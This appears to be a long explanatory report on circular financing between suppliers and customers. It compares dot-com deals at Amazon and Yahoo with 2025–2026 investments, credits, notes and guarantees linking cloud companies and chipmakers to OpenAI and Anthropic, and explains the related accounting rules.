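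The $79 million of revenue that Amazon received in shares was just under 3% of its $2.76 billion of sales. It mattered more for profit, because placement on a website costs little to provide. Services brought in 6% of Amazon's sales but 17% of its gross profit. Amazon calculated that its gross margin would have been 21% without the partnerships, compared with the 24% it reported. Investors were watching that margin closely, since Amazon lost $864 million on operations that year.

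Some of the cash may have been circular too. Amazon invested $362 million in cash in other companies in 1999. In 2000 it invested another $62 million, mainly in its partners. Over the same two years, partners and others paid or owed it $104 million in cash for services under these agreements, about a quarter of what it invested. Individual dollars can't be traced through Amazon's accounts, and some of the companies it invested in may have bought nothing from it.

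Amazon recorded a net accounting gain of $6 million when its partner living.com went bankrupt in 2000. It wrote off the $14 million that remained of its investment, but it no longer had to provide the placement that living.com had paid for in advance, so it recorded the remaining $20 million of unearned revenue as a gain.

The $500 million of commitments also shrank. During 2000 Amazon amended several agreements to reduce the cash it would receive, shorten the contracts, or both. When it shortened a contract, Amazon spread the unearned revenue it had already recorded over the new term, which could raise near-term revenue even as the partnership was winding down.

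Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, made informal inquiries about the accounting for some of the early deals. Amazon responded that it had reviewed its accounting with its auditors and believed it was appropriate. Unlike most companies in this section, Amazon disclosed the split between cash and shares. Holding the shares was risky, and the market value of Amazon's stakes in listed affiliates fell from $409 million to $12 million during 2000.

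### The loop at Yahoo

Yahoo, the most visited website of the period, is the usual example of circular revenue in the dot-com boom, although the money circulated much less directly. Paul Graham, a programmer who joined Yahoo in 1998 when it bought his startup, gives the best-known account in *What Happened to Yahoo* (2010). He describes the company as the beneficiary of "a de facto Ponzi scheme". Yahoo's fast revenue growth excited investors about the internet, so they put money into new startups. The startups spent it on Yahoo advertising to attract visitors, which increased Yahoo's revenue further and drew in more investors.

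Venture capitalists chose the startups and bore the losses. Yahoo didn't have to invest in the startups, and it collected cash from customers who could have advertised elsewhere. It received no shares, so it had no stake to mark up. It also had no contract in which it could overstate the value of its advertising to make a startup look more valuable.

Graham argues that Yahoo's sales both depended on investors' enthusiasm and fed it. "Ponzi scheme" is too harsh a term if taken literally, because Yahoo delivered the advertisements it sold. In a Ponzi scheme, the organizer has no real business and pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

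Graham also thinks advertisers were overpaying. When he showed Jerry Yang, one of Yahoo's founders, a way to rank shopping results by how much money each link would bring in, Yang seemed uninterested. Graham later concluded that Yahoo would have earned less by charging what its traffic was worth. In a footnote, he recalls that Yahoo created a pets page to start a bidding war among three pet-supply startups.

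Yahoo's filings show little direct circularity. In its annual report for 1999, Yahoo said barter had provided less than 10% of its revenue in each of the previous three years. It valued barter at the price of comparable cash sales if that was easier to establish than the value of what it received. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that owned 23% of Yahoo, and its subsidiaries bought advertising that provided about 1% of Yahoo's revenue in 1998 and 1999, down from 3% in 1997. Yahoo said the prices were comparable to those paid by similar customers. About 5,200 customers advertised on Yahoo in 1999, and none provided 10% or more of its revenue.

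These figures do not rule out some revenue from circular deals. Ten percent of Yahoo's 1999 revenue was $59 million, about as much as its net profit, though barter usually brings matching expenses and so adds less to profit than to sales. The SoftBank figure covers only companies that SoftBank consolidated in its accounts, not every startup it held a minority stake in. But neither gap is large enough to explain the rise in Yahoo's revenue from $84 million in 1997 to $589 million in 1999.

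None of this contradicts Graham, because the loop he describes consists of ordinary cash sales to unrelated customers, which would not show up as barter or related-party sales. Those sales would count as outside revenue under the definition used earlier, since the money came from neither Yahoo nor its partners. This is a weakness of the measure, because revenue from outsiders can still depend on a boom that the supplier is helping to sustain.

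A better test is how much Yahoo relied on internet companies. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, cites an estimate that internet companies' share of Yahoo's revenue had fallen from 47% to 40%. Across the web, their share of the top 200 online advertisers had grown from 54% in July 1999 to 68%, according to Internet News' *Dot-Coms Still Dominant Online Advertisers* (2000). Pinsent Masons' *Luke warm reaction to Yahoo financial results* reports that the number of advertisers on Yahoo fell from 3,675 to 3,450 in the third quarter of 2000, and that Yahoo blamed difficulties among internet firms. Yahoo's revenue still reached a record that quarter.

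There is good evidence that startups' money flowed to Yahoo, but less evidence for the other half of the loop, in which Yahoo's growth drew investors to startups. That half is plausible, but investors had plenty of other reasons for excitement, including the share prices of newly listed companies, and Graham does not estimate how much Yahoo's results added. More than half of Yahoo's revenue also came from customers that were not internet companies. CNNMoney (2001) reported that by January 2001 Yahoo's finance chief expected these customers to supply 75% to 80% of that year's revenue.

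### How advertising space differs from computing time

Unsold advertising space and computing time can't be stored and sold later, so a supplier with spare capacity has an incentive to trade it for shares, even shares of doubtful value. In both businesses, list prices can also be far above what customers pay.

How far above is hard to establish, but Yahoo's case is suggestive. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Yahoo charged advertisers $150 per thousand impressions, compared with an internet average of $5, where an impression is normally one appearance of an advertisement on a page. Based on the December figures in its annual report, and excluding Yahoo Japan, Yahoo served about 310 million pages a day in 1999, or 113 billion over the year. Its advertising revenue was $530 million, or about $4.70 per thousand pages.

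The $150 per thousand impressions was probably Yahoo's price for its best positions, since earning that much on every page would have brought in $17 billion in advertising revenue. Most pages must have carried cheap advertisements or none. The magazine also seems to define an impression as something closer to a click, which would make the price less surprising. A startup that accepted Yahoo's ordinary space at $150 per thousand as payment for its shares might have received about three cents' worth of advertising for each dollar of shares.

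The biggest difference between internet advertising and computing power is the cost of supplying them. Yahoo's direct costs were 17% of its revenue in 1999, including content and internet connections it needed whether or not it sold advertising. Filling an empty banner on a page a visitor was already loading cost almost nothing. Microsoft, by contrast, expected to spend 42% of list price to serve OpenAI in 2016.

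The cloud company in the opening example spent $520 million on its stake. A website that replaced the $800 million of credits with unsold banner ads, which cost 5 cents on the dollar to supply, would have spent $240 million, including the cash. With no cash in the deal, it would have spent $40 million. It could then have made money even if the shares turned out to be worth a tenth of their stated price, so it would have had little reason to be selective about startups.

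A television network has a limited number of minutes to sell, but advertising space on the web grew with its audience. Yahoo's page views more than doubled between December 1998 and December 1999, which gave it more space to fill, while its direct costs fell from 21% of revenue to 17%. In July 2000 The Motley Fool's *Can Yahoo! Survive the Ad Crunch?* (2000) pointed out that Yahoo had the most traffic and so needed more advertisers than anyone else, just as startups were finding it harder to raise money.

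A cloud company has to buy chips and build data centers, often with borrowed money, before it can offer credits, and the chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. When computing is scarce, providing credits also means giving up sales to other customers. Compute credits are therefore a more expensive way to buy shares than unsold banner space, which was a by-product of a website's popularity, so a cloud company has more to lose if it picks the wrong startup.

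An AI developer has to get computing power from someone, but a health site in 1999 could have bought less advertising and grown more slowly.

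## How AI suppliers fund their customers

AI suppliers fund their customers in several ways, which differ in how directly the money returns to the supplier. At one extreme, a cloud company pays for shares with computing, and no money moves. At the other, a chipmaker promises to cover part of a loss if its customer defaults years from now. The more directly the money returns, the more the supplier's own prices can affect the startup's stated valuation. Most of the largest recent investments by suppliers involve cash, so valuing computing credits at list price distorts only some of the deals that people call circular.

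### Microsoft and OpenAI: computing for shares

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI come closest to the opening example. According to the FTC staff report, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, then built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. The companies reaffirmed the exclusivity in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. Whatever form the investments took, OpenAI had to buy its cloud services from Microsoft.

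The companies did not announce how much of the $10 billion was cash. In November 2023 the news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of it and that a significant portion would come as cloud computing, in installments. A year later Microsoft's accounts still listed "total funding commitments of $13 billion", which covers money promised as well as money paid.

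Without the split between cash and credits, the investment's value can only be estimated from assumed figures. If half of the $10 billion was credits and OpenAI would have paid 60 cents in cash for each dollar of credits, the investment was worth $8 billion. If credits made up 80%, at the same 60 cents, it was worth $6.8 billion.

A second difficulty is that the usual calculation divides the investment by the percentage of the company it bought. Microsoft instead had a right to part of OpenAI's future profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, and the FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of its ownership. A capped claim on profits isn't comparable with an ordinary share, so any valuation based on it is unreliable, even if Microsoft's investment was entirely cash.

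When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, which the companies valued at roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft announced no new investment alongside that promise, so on its own it is better described as a very large customer order than as a circular deal.

Smaller deals of this kind are hard to identify because companies often don't announce the form of payment. In July 2026 Nvidia said it would invest in Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The deal would let the startup increase its computing tenfold, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, which found the details thin. Nvidia could be paying in cash, in chips or in both. (The large clouds also give credits to thousands of young companies through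 their startup programs, but they generally take no shares in return, so those credits can't inflate a valuation.)

### Broadcom and Anthropic: rent that turns into debt

Broadcom, a chip company that develops Google's AI chips together with Google, has agreed to accept IOUs from Anthropic instead of money. The chips, called TPUs, compete with Nvidia's. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. (Data centers are measured by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt can power up to 750,000 American homes.)

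An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. Anthropic can cover the fee by issuing notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract, Broadcom will never pay out any of this sum in cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it, so a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion over five years at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

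This resembles payment in credits, because the supplier provides the use of its product and gets a financial claim in return. But the claim is debt, so an inflated rent would inflate the debt, not the valuation. Outsiders can't check the rent, since Anthropic blacked out the price per "pod" of chips in the public copy.

The notes carry 9% interest, so Anthropic has good reason to use them only when it can't raise money more cheaply. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon held every outstanding Anthropic note, so Anthropic had apparently not drawn on Broadcom's line by the end of September 2026. It may be best to think of the $42 billion as expensive backup funding.

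### When tied cash works like credits

Tied cash can have the same effect as credits. Suppose the cloud company in the opening example had invested the full $1 billion in cash, and the startup had promised to spend $800 million of it on computing at list price. The startup would end up with $200 million in cash and the same computing as before. The cloud company would get $800 million back and spend $320 million supplying the machines, so it would still be out $520 million. The valuation would still be 47% too high, but now nothing in the announcement would suggest it.

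Suppose instead that the startup gets the 40% discount an ordinary cash customer could have negotiated. Its $800 million then buys computing with a list price of $1.33 billion. The startup has paid what the computing is worth, so the $10 billion valuation is correct.

The question for tied cash is therefore what the startup pays for computing. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents from up to September 2024. They found that some of the discounts the cloud companies gave these partners were significantly larger than certain discounts they advertised to the public.

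Even the public discounts could be large. Google offered about 56% off some of its GPU machines in the United States to anyone who committed for three years. For those machines, v is at most about 0.44, well below the 0.6 in the example. The same discounts make tied cash look better, because if Anthropic and OpenAI were paying much less than list price, the cash invested in them was not flowing back through inflated bills.

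The staff could not tell whether an AI partner paid more or less than a similar customer with no investor behind it, because other large customers also negotiate private discounts, which the staff did not study.

The staff also suggested that a cloud company may use purchase commitments to limit its potential losses, a motive for circular spending unrelated to valuations. According to public reports, Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than that, at least $3 billion, on Google's cloud. Anthropic's $4 billion minimum commitment to Amazon can't be compared with Amazon's investment this way, because it excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for the second half of the money.

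In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), then an FTC commissioner, welcomed most of the study but dissented from its section on possible harms to competition. She added that she did not agree with everything else in the study, but she did not mention its finding of circular spending. Andrew Ferguson, another commissioner, joined her statement. They mainly suggested that future work examine whether such partnerships could restrict speech. The dispute inside the agency was about how the partnerships might affect competition.

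### What Amazon and Google agreed with Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic filed to list its shares on the stock market in October 2026. The filing, known as an S-1, provides much better information about the company's contracts with its suppliers, and an amended version in November updated the amounts. The table combines funding terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with purchase commitments from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The figure for Microsoft's investment is the one the companies announced in November 2025.

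| Supplier | Investment agreed | Condition for the rest | Minimum purchases by Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion paid, up to $20 billion more | Revenue targets and terms of other computing contracts | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $5 billion paid, up to $15 billion more | Milestones for computing capacity | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
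| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | Not announced | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the computing capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can leave the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem, but it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

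The investors are much less tightly bound. Google's further $20 billion is available until December 2030, but Google can put off the part that depends on revenue if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past. Still, the condition makes Google's money most dependable when Anthropic is doing well and needs it least. The $121.3 billion has no matching clause that reduces it if revenue falls short.

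Amazon invests its remaining money in blocks of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches the capacity milestones by taking on more of Amazon's machines. This arrangement probably resembles credits more than any other 2026 investment does. The exact milestones and Google's revenue targets are secret.

Amazon's older investments in Anthropic were loans that could convert into shares. It lent $8.0 billion this way between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Loans of $6.2 billion, which carry no interest, have not converted because doing so would take Amazon's stake above the 12% limit in its contract. Google's limit is 14.99%, and either company can waive its own limit.

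When those loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic. Amazon has such debts because it buys from Anthropic as well as selling to it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Anthropic's models in their own products and also sell the models to other businesses through their clouds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. So some of the money Amazon pays Anthropic comes from customers, such as banks or hospitals, that want to use Claude, Anthropic's model.

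### How much of the spending can suppliers fund?

Under the agreements in the table, the three cloud companies may invest up to $55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has to spend at least $276.2 billion with them. This new investment could cover about a fifth of that spending. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders or investors that are not its suppliers.

This is a big change from the partnerships in the FTC study, where the investments and the publicly known commitments were of similar size, and it weakens the idea that the money moves in a closed loop. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so it couldn't have paid those bills without investors. In the first half of 2026, the same costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, and in the third quarter they were 58%. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing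 bill, although it still has other costs and some of its revenue comes from its own suppliers.

The size of the commitments also makes the price of computing matter much more than it did. Amazon could invest up to $20 billion under the 2026 agreement, while Anthropic must buy at least $110 billion of services. If Amazon's prices were 10% above what an unrelated customer would pay, Anthropic would overpay by $10 billion over the life of the contract, half of the most Amazon could invest. If they were 10% below, Amazon would subsidize Anthropic by about $12 billion. Anthropic withheld many of the commercial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it pays more or less than an unrelated customer would.

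Even if Anthropic were overpaying for computing, its valuation would not necessarily be too high, because outside investors see the whole computing bill in its accounts and can lower their offers. Many of them had also invested their own cash by the time of the November filing. Anthropic sold shares at $58.90 each in a round in May and June (adjusted for a later share split), and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Those sales are a far better check on the price than anything available for judging OpenAI's 2023 valuation.

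Some of the spending described in the filing is less certain than the three minimums. Anthropic has signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, and those with Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31% of that. Up to $120.5 billion would go to SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but either side can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It left this estimate out of its table of commitments because the sum depends on prices, delivery and other conditions. Adding these amounts as if they were equally certain would repeat the mistake behind the popular trillion-dollar totals.

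Companies have to list their main shareholders and their deals with them, but the rules are based on voting shares, and Amazon and Google hold nonvoting ones. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the largest relationships in the filing therefore fall outside the sections meant to show related parties. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic as "a private company" in its 2026 filings rather than naming it.

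### Money that comes back through a third company

The money Nvidia invests in Anthropic returns to Nvidia less directly. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. The minimum in the later filing is 50% larger.

Microsoft runs that computing on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic spends Nvidia's money on Azure, Microsoft receives it and has a reason to order more chips from Nvidia. Only part of each dollar can return to Nvidia, because Microsoft also pays for buildings and power and keeps some as profit. Microsoft might have bought the same chips anyway for another customer.

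This makes the effect on Nvidia's sales hard to measure, even with access to every contract. But a deal among three companies offers less opportunity to inflate a valuation than a deal between two. Nvidia doesn't set Azure's prices, and Microsoft has no obvious reason to overcharge Anthropic to make Nvidia's stake look more valuable.

### Nvidia and OpenAI: from a letter to a guarantee

Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, set out in a letter of intent in September 2025, never took effect in its original form. A letter of intent records what companies hope to agree on and usually isn't binding. Nvidia would have paid in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with each payment tied to and following another delivery of chips.

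According to reports in July 2026, Nvidia was in talks about a $250 billion guarantee for a data center in southern Ohio that OpenAI would use, and perhaps a second deal to finance $350 billion of chips. Axios reported that Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in one morning.

The contract Nvidia signed on August 17 is narrower. Dina (2026) explains the terms in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the site, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Nvidia guarantees the value of the finished buildings, up to $105 billion. In return, it becomes the only supplier of AI chips for the first half of the site and gets a stake in SB Energy. The stake involves a $1.5 billion investment, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

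Nvidia pays on the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent. If it can't, it must try to sell the buildings. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a group of buildings at $10 billion and the best offer was $7 billion, Nvidia would owe the remaining $3 billion, and OpenAI would have to repay Nvidia.

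That last promise is worth less than it sounds, because if OpenAI has just become insolvent, Nvidia will be one of many creditors seeking payment. The buildings would probably still be worth something to someone else, whereas lenders could not expect the same of a promise backed only by OpenAI's rent. A general slump in AI would be bad for Nvidia, because OpenAI would be in trouble just when nobody else wanted the buildings.

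Nvidia will spend nothing on its guarantee for OpenAI if OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) made the guarantee sound like a purchase by reporting that Nvidia had agreed to "spend" as much as $105 billion. The buildings are unfinished, and the first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028.

The drop from $250 billion to $105 billion partly reflects a smaller project. The signed guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option on another 3.75. At the same rate per gigawatt, backing the whole 8-gigawatt site would come to about $198 billion.

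A guarantee like this can still be worth a lot to OpenAI, because lenders charge less interest when a rich company backs the project. Lowering the rate on $50 billion of debt by one percentage point would save $500 million a year. But Nvidia isn't buying OpenAI's shares through the guarantee, so the contract doesn't set a valuation for OpenAI or let anyone count chips at list price.

### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

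Broadcom has given a similar guarantee for chips instead of buildings. In June 2026, investors led by the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone lent $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Anthropic has committed to lease the systems for five years, and its payments go toward the loan's interest and principal.

Broadcom backs $30 billion of the loans, according to the research group Epoch AI, or $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Forkast, a news site, reports that Broadcom covers the shortfall if Anthropic defaults or the chips resell for too little. This guarantee is separate from the $42 billion of notes used to pay rent on equipment that Broadcom leases to Anthropic.

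Epoch AI points out that the lenders of the other $4.5 billion accepted direct exposure to Anthropic. This is decent evidence that outsiders would lend to Anthropic without a supplier's help, but it doesn't show that they would have lent the full $34.5 billion on acceptable terms. Epoch AI also notes that Broadcom's support lowered the interest rate on most of the debt, and a lower rate makes it easier to order more chips.

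Chips are riskier to guarantee than buildings. A data center may be useful for decades, but a five-year-old AI chip competes with much faster ones. If Anthropic stopped paying in the fourth year, Broadcom might have to cover a larger fraction of the remaining debt, although the debt should also be smaller by then.

### AMD and OpenAI: shares for the customer

In October 2025 OpenAI committed to install six gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. In exchange, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to use the warrants in stages. The first stage depends on installing the first gigawatt, planned for the second half of 2026. Later stages also require AMD's share price to reach certain targets, the last of which is $600.

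AMD gives OpenAI its own shares for buying chips, whereas CBS took shares in its customers and Amazon let its customers pay in their own shares. AMD's shares are in effect a discount. If OpenAI buys $1 billion of chips and earns shares worth $100 million, its net cost is $900 million. If OpenAI then sells the shares and puts the money toward its next order, people who buy AMD's shares on the stock market are helping to pay for AMD's chips.

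At $600 a share, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD doesn't have to find that money, because the cost falls on its existing shareholders, who would own a smaller part of the company. They would be unlikely to object if the price had risen that far. AMD's shares rose by more than 20% on the day of the announcement.

AMD's deal with OpenAI was a signed agreement, unlike Nvidia's letter of intent two weeks earlier, and AMD issued the warrants at once. But OpenAI does not yet own the shares, and most of the warrants will never be usable if it installs only one gigawatt of AMD chips or if AMD's share price stays low.

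### Where the list price matters

Only the first form in the table puts the supplier's list price directly into the startup's valuation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft funded Anthropic with tied cash, where the list price can affect the valuation only if the startup pays it. The available evidence on discounts suggests that the largest AI developers paid less than list price. The 47% overstatement in the opening example is therefore a poor guide to the largest deals of 2026, although it may fit part of Microsoft's earlier investment in OpenAI.

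| Form | Main examples | What the supplier provides | Does list price enter the startup's valuation? | Who bears the loss if the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for shares | Microsoft and OpenAI, in part | Computing | Yes, if the parties count credits at list price | The supplier loses what the computing cost it |
| Notes for rent | Broadcom and Anthropic | Use of chips, on credit | No, but an inflated rent would inflate the debt | The supplier, for any unpaid notes |
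| Tied cash | Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Anthropic | Cash | Only if the startup overpays for computing | The supplier loses its investment, less its profit on sales to the startup |
| Guarantee | Nvidia for OpenAI's site, Broadcom for Anthropic's chips | A promise to cover a shortfall | No | The supplier up to its limit, then owners and lenders |
| Shares for the customer | AMD and OpenAI | Its own shares | No | The supplier's shareholders, who have given up part of the company for orders that stop |

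## When a supplier can count its own investment as revenue

Amazon recorded revenue in 2000 when its partners paid it in shares. A cloud company that accepts shares as payment for computing may be able to do the same today. How much it can record depends on accounting rules that grew out of simpler deals, in which two websites advertised on each other.

Websites in the late 1990s often swapped banner ads without paying cash. Each site recorded a sale for the space it gave up and an equal advertising expense for the space it received. Profit stayed the same, but revenue rose by the managers' estimate of what the space was worth.

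### The rule on advertising swaps

The SEC's *Letter From the Chief Accountant* of October 18, 1999, raised the issue of "diversity in practice" in accounting for these swaps and noted how much weight investors gave to revenue when they valued internet companies.

The Emerging Issues Task Force (EITF) responded in January 2000. This committee settles questions for the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules. The task force's rule, EITF 99-17, let a company record revenue from a swap only if it had sold similar advertising in the previous six months for cash, or for something it could readily turn into a known amount of cash. The buyers in those sales had to be unrelated to the other party in the swap.

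A company could record at most one dollar of barter revenue for each dollar of similar advertising it had sold for cash. A website that had sold $1 million of banners for cash and swapped $3 million of similar ones could record at most $1 million of barter revenue. It had to record the rest at the book value of the ad space, which was usually zero. The equivalent British rule, from the Urgent Issues Task Force (UITF), also required that substantially all of a company's advertising revenue in the period come from cash sales.

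In *Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms*, Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal (2002) examined the 1999 annual reports of 272 listed internet companies. They judged that 125 had the opportunity to report barter revenue, and 50 of those disclosed doing so. Another 69 disclosed nothing either way, so the number that reported barter revenue could be well above 50.

Few companies disclosed how much revenue they got from barter. Among those that did, barter added an average of $25 to every $100 of ordinary revenue at seven online retailers, $12 at five portals and $10 at 14 content sites. Bowen and colleagues did not trust these amounts enough to use them in their statistical tests. They also quote a Fortune report that some startups got half their revenue from barter and that SportsLine, the site CBS invested in, could get more than 18% of its revenue that way.

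Companies had a reason to want revenue even when it brought no profit. In the same study, each extra dollar of quarterly revenue was associated with about $70 of market value, after controlling for profit, book value and total assets. For the loss-making majority, it was about $36, or $9 per dollar of annual revenue. This is only a correlation, and investors may have paid less for barter revenue when they knew about it.

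Companies that were using up cash faster, or that had busier message boards on the investing site Motley Fool, were more likely to report barter revenue, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Companies with barter revenue also formed more marketing and content alliances, which may reflect a more innocent motive, since a swap is a cheap way to try out a partner.

EITF 99-17 was easy to get around. Two websites could each pay the other $1 million in cash for banners, and each would appear to have made a cash sale. AOL's breaches, covered in the next section, were more elaborate. The rule also didn't end barter revenue. Ten companies in the sample disclosed it for the first time in 2000, while two stopped reporting it because they had made no swaps that year. Some of the ten may have bartered earlier and only begun to disclose it under the new rules.

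### Shares received as payment

In 2014 FASB replaced the barter rule, and most of its other rules on revenue, with a single standard, ASC 606. A company used to look at what it had charged others for the advertising it gave up, but under ASC 606 it starts with the value of what it receives. In a circular deal, it often receives shares in a startup, and those shares have no market price.

The cloud company first has to decide whether the shares are payment for computing. FASB clarified in 2025 that ASC 606 applies first when a customer pays in shares or warrants. Crowe's *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers*, an accounting firm's guide, advises companies to check whether they received the shares for a product or under an investment or financing arrangement that other rules might cover. This is hard to determine when the parties meant the deal to be both a sale and an investment.

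If the shares are payment, the company estimates, as of the date the contract begins, their fair value, which is roughly what an unrelated buyer would pay for them. It records that amount as revenue as it supplies the computing. If it can't reasonably estimate the value of the shares, it uses the computing's standalone selling price, which is the price it charges similar customers for computing alone. It can't presume that this is the list price.

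The date used to value the shares matters because a startup's shares can change a lot in value over two years. In a staff memo, FASB (2015) noted that companies were interpreting the new standard differently on this point, and the board later chose the start of the contract. If the startup's shares double in value after a year, the cloud company's second-year revenue stays the same, and any gain appears among its investments. Amazon followed a similar principle in its 2000 accounts, so it could keep reporting revenue from partners whose shares had collapsed.

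In the running example, the cloud company gave $200 million in cash and $800 million in credits for a tenth of the startup. Write V for the startup's valuation, s for the fraction bought and C for the cash. The payment for the computing is the value of the shares minus the cash:

revenue = sV − C

At the stated valuation of $10 billion, that comes to $800 million, or $400 million a year, the same as if the startup had paid list price. At the cash-equivalent valuation of $6.8 billion, it comes to $480 million, or $240 million a year. Supplying the computing costs $160 million a year in both cases, so yearly gross profit is either $240 million or $80 million. Overstating the valuation by 47% therefore overstates revenue by 67% and triples gross profit.

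Banner swaps were very different because they added an expense for every dollar of revenue. A company that receives shares gets an asset, so its only expense against the revenue is the cost of supplying the product. If some credits expire unused, the cloud company would generally record that part as revenue too, since it keeps the shares and owes nothing more.

The accounting doesn't change what the cloud company earns in the end. It spent $520 million on the deal, so if it eventually sells the stake for $1 billion, its total profit is $480 million. The table adds a third possibility, in which the company treats the whole deal as an investment, records no sale and carries the shares at cost.

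| Treatment | Revenue per year | Gross profit per year | Recorded cost of stake | Gain on sale at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, with shares at the stated valuation | $400 million | $240 million | $1,000 million | None |
| Sale, with shares at the cash-equivalent valuation | $240 million | $80 million | $680 million | $320 million |
| Investment only | None | None | $520 million | $480 million |

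The total is the same in every row, but shareholders may expect a profit of $240 million a year from selling computing to continue, while they shouldn't expect a one-time gain on selling shares to recur.

### When a supplier must deduct its investment

With tied cash, the startup pays its bills in dollars, and the supplier has to work out whether to subtract the money it put in. Deloitte's *6.6 Consideration Payable to a Customer*, part of the accounting firm's guide to ASC 606, gives the test:

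- A payment to a customer reduces revenue unless it buys a distinct good or service from that customer.
- If the payment is more than the fair value of that good or service, the excess reduces revenue.
- If the supplier can't reasonably estimate the fair value, the whole payment reduces revenue.

For example, a company sells goods for $10,000 and pays the same customer $1,000 for a service worth $600. Its revenue is $9,600. If it can't put a value on the service, its revenue is $9,000.

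"Distinct" means that the supplier can benefit from what it buys from the customer by itself and can separate it from the sale. An older version of the test, which FASB considers similar, was whether the supplier could have got the same benefit from someone who wasn't buying its products. A manufacturer that pays a shop for a good shelf position fails the test, because the position is worthless to the manufacturer unless the shop stocks its goods.

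The test covers goods and services and does not mention buying shares in a customer, so applying it to share purchases takes some interpretation. Shares seem to pass fairly easily, because the cloud company can hold or sell them whether or not the startup ever buys more computing. On that reading, a supplier that buys shares at fair value can record the full sale as revenue, even if the startup pays with the supplier's own money.

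The shares might not be distinct, however. When a supplier buys advertising from a shop, Deloitte suggests considering whether the supplier would still buy it if it weren't selling products to the shop. Similarly, the cloud company in the FTC study that put the cloud commitment first might not have bought the shares without that commitment. An auditor would probably still accept that the shares are distinct, but would have good reason to examine the price closely.

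In the cash version of the example, the cloud company invests $1 billion and the startup spends $800 million of it on computing at list price. If the shares are worth $680 million, the cloud company has overpaid by $320 million and has to deduct that from its sales. Its revenue falls to $480 million, the same as when it paid in credits and valued the shares correctly. It deducts the $320 million gradually, taking 40 cents off each dollar it bills.

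A company may still have to apply the test if it signs the investment and the computing contract separately. A FASB question-and-answer on PwC's website describes two readings of the standard, under which companies test either every payment to a customer or only payments within the sales contract and any contracts combined with it for accounting purposes. Deloitte says a company doesn't have to document every payment separately but should test those it can link economically to the sale. So having different teams handle the two agreements isn't enough to avoid the test.

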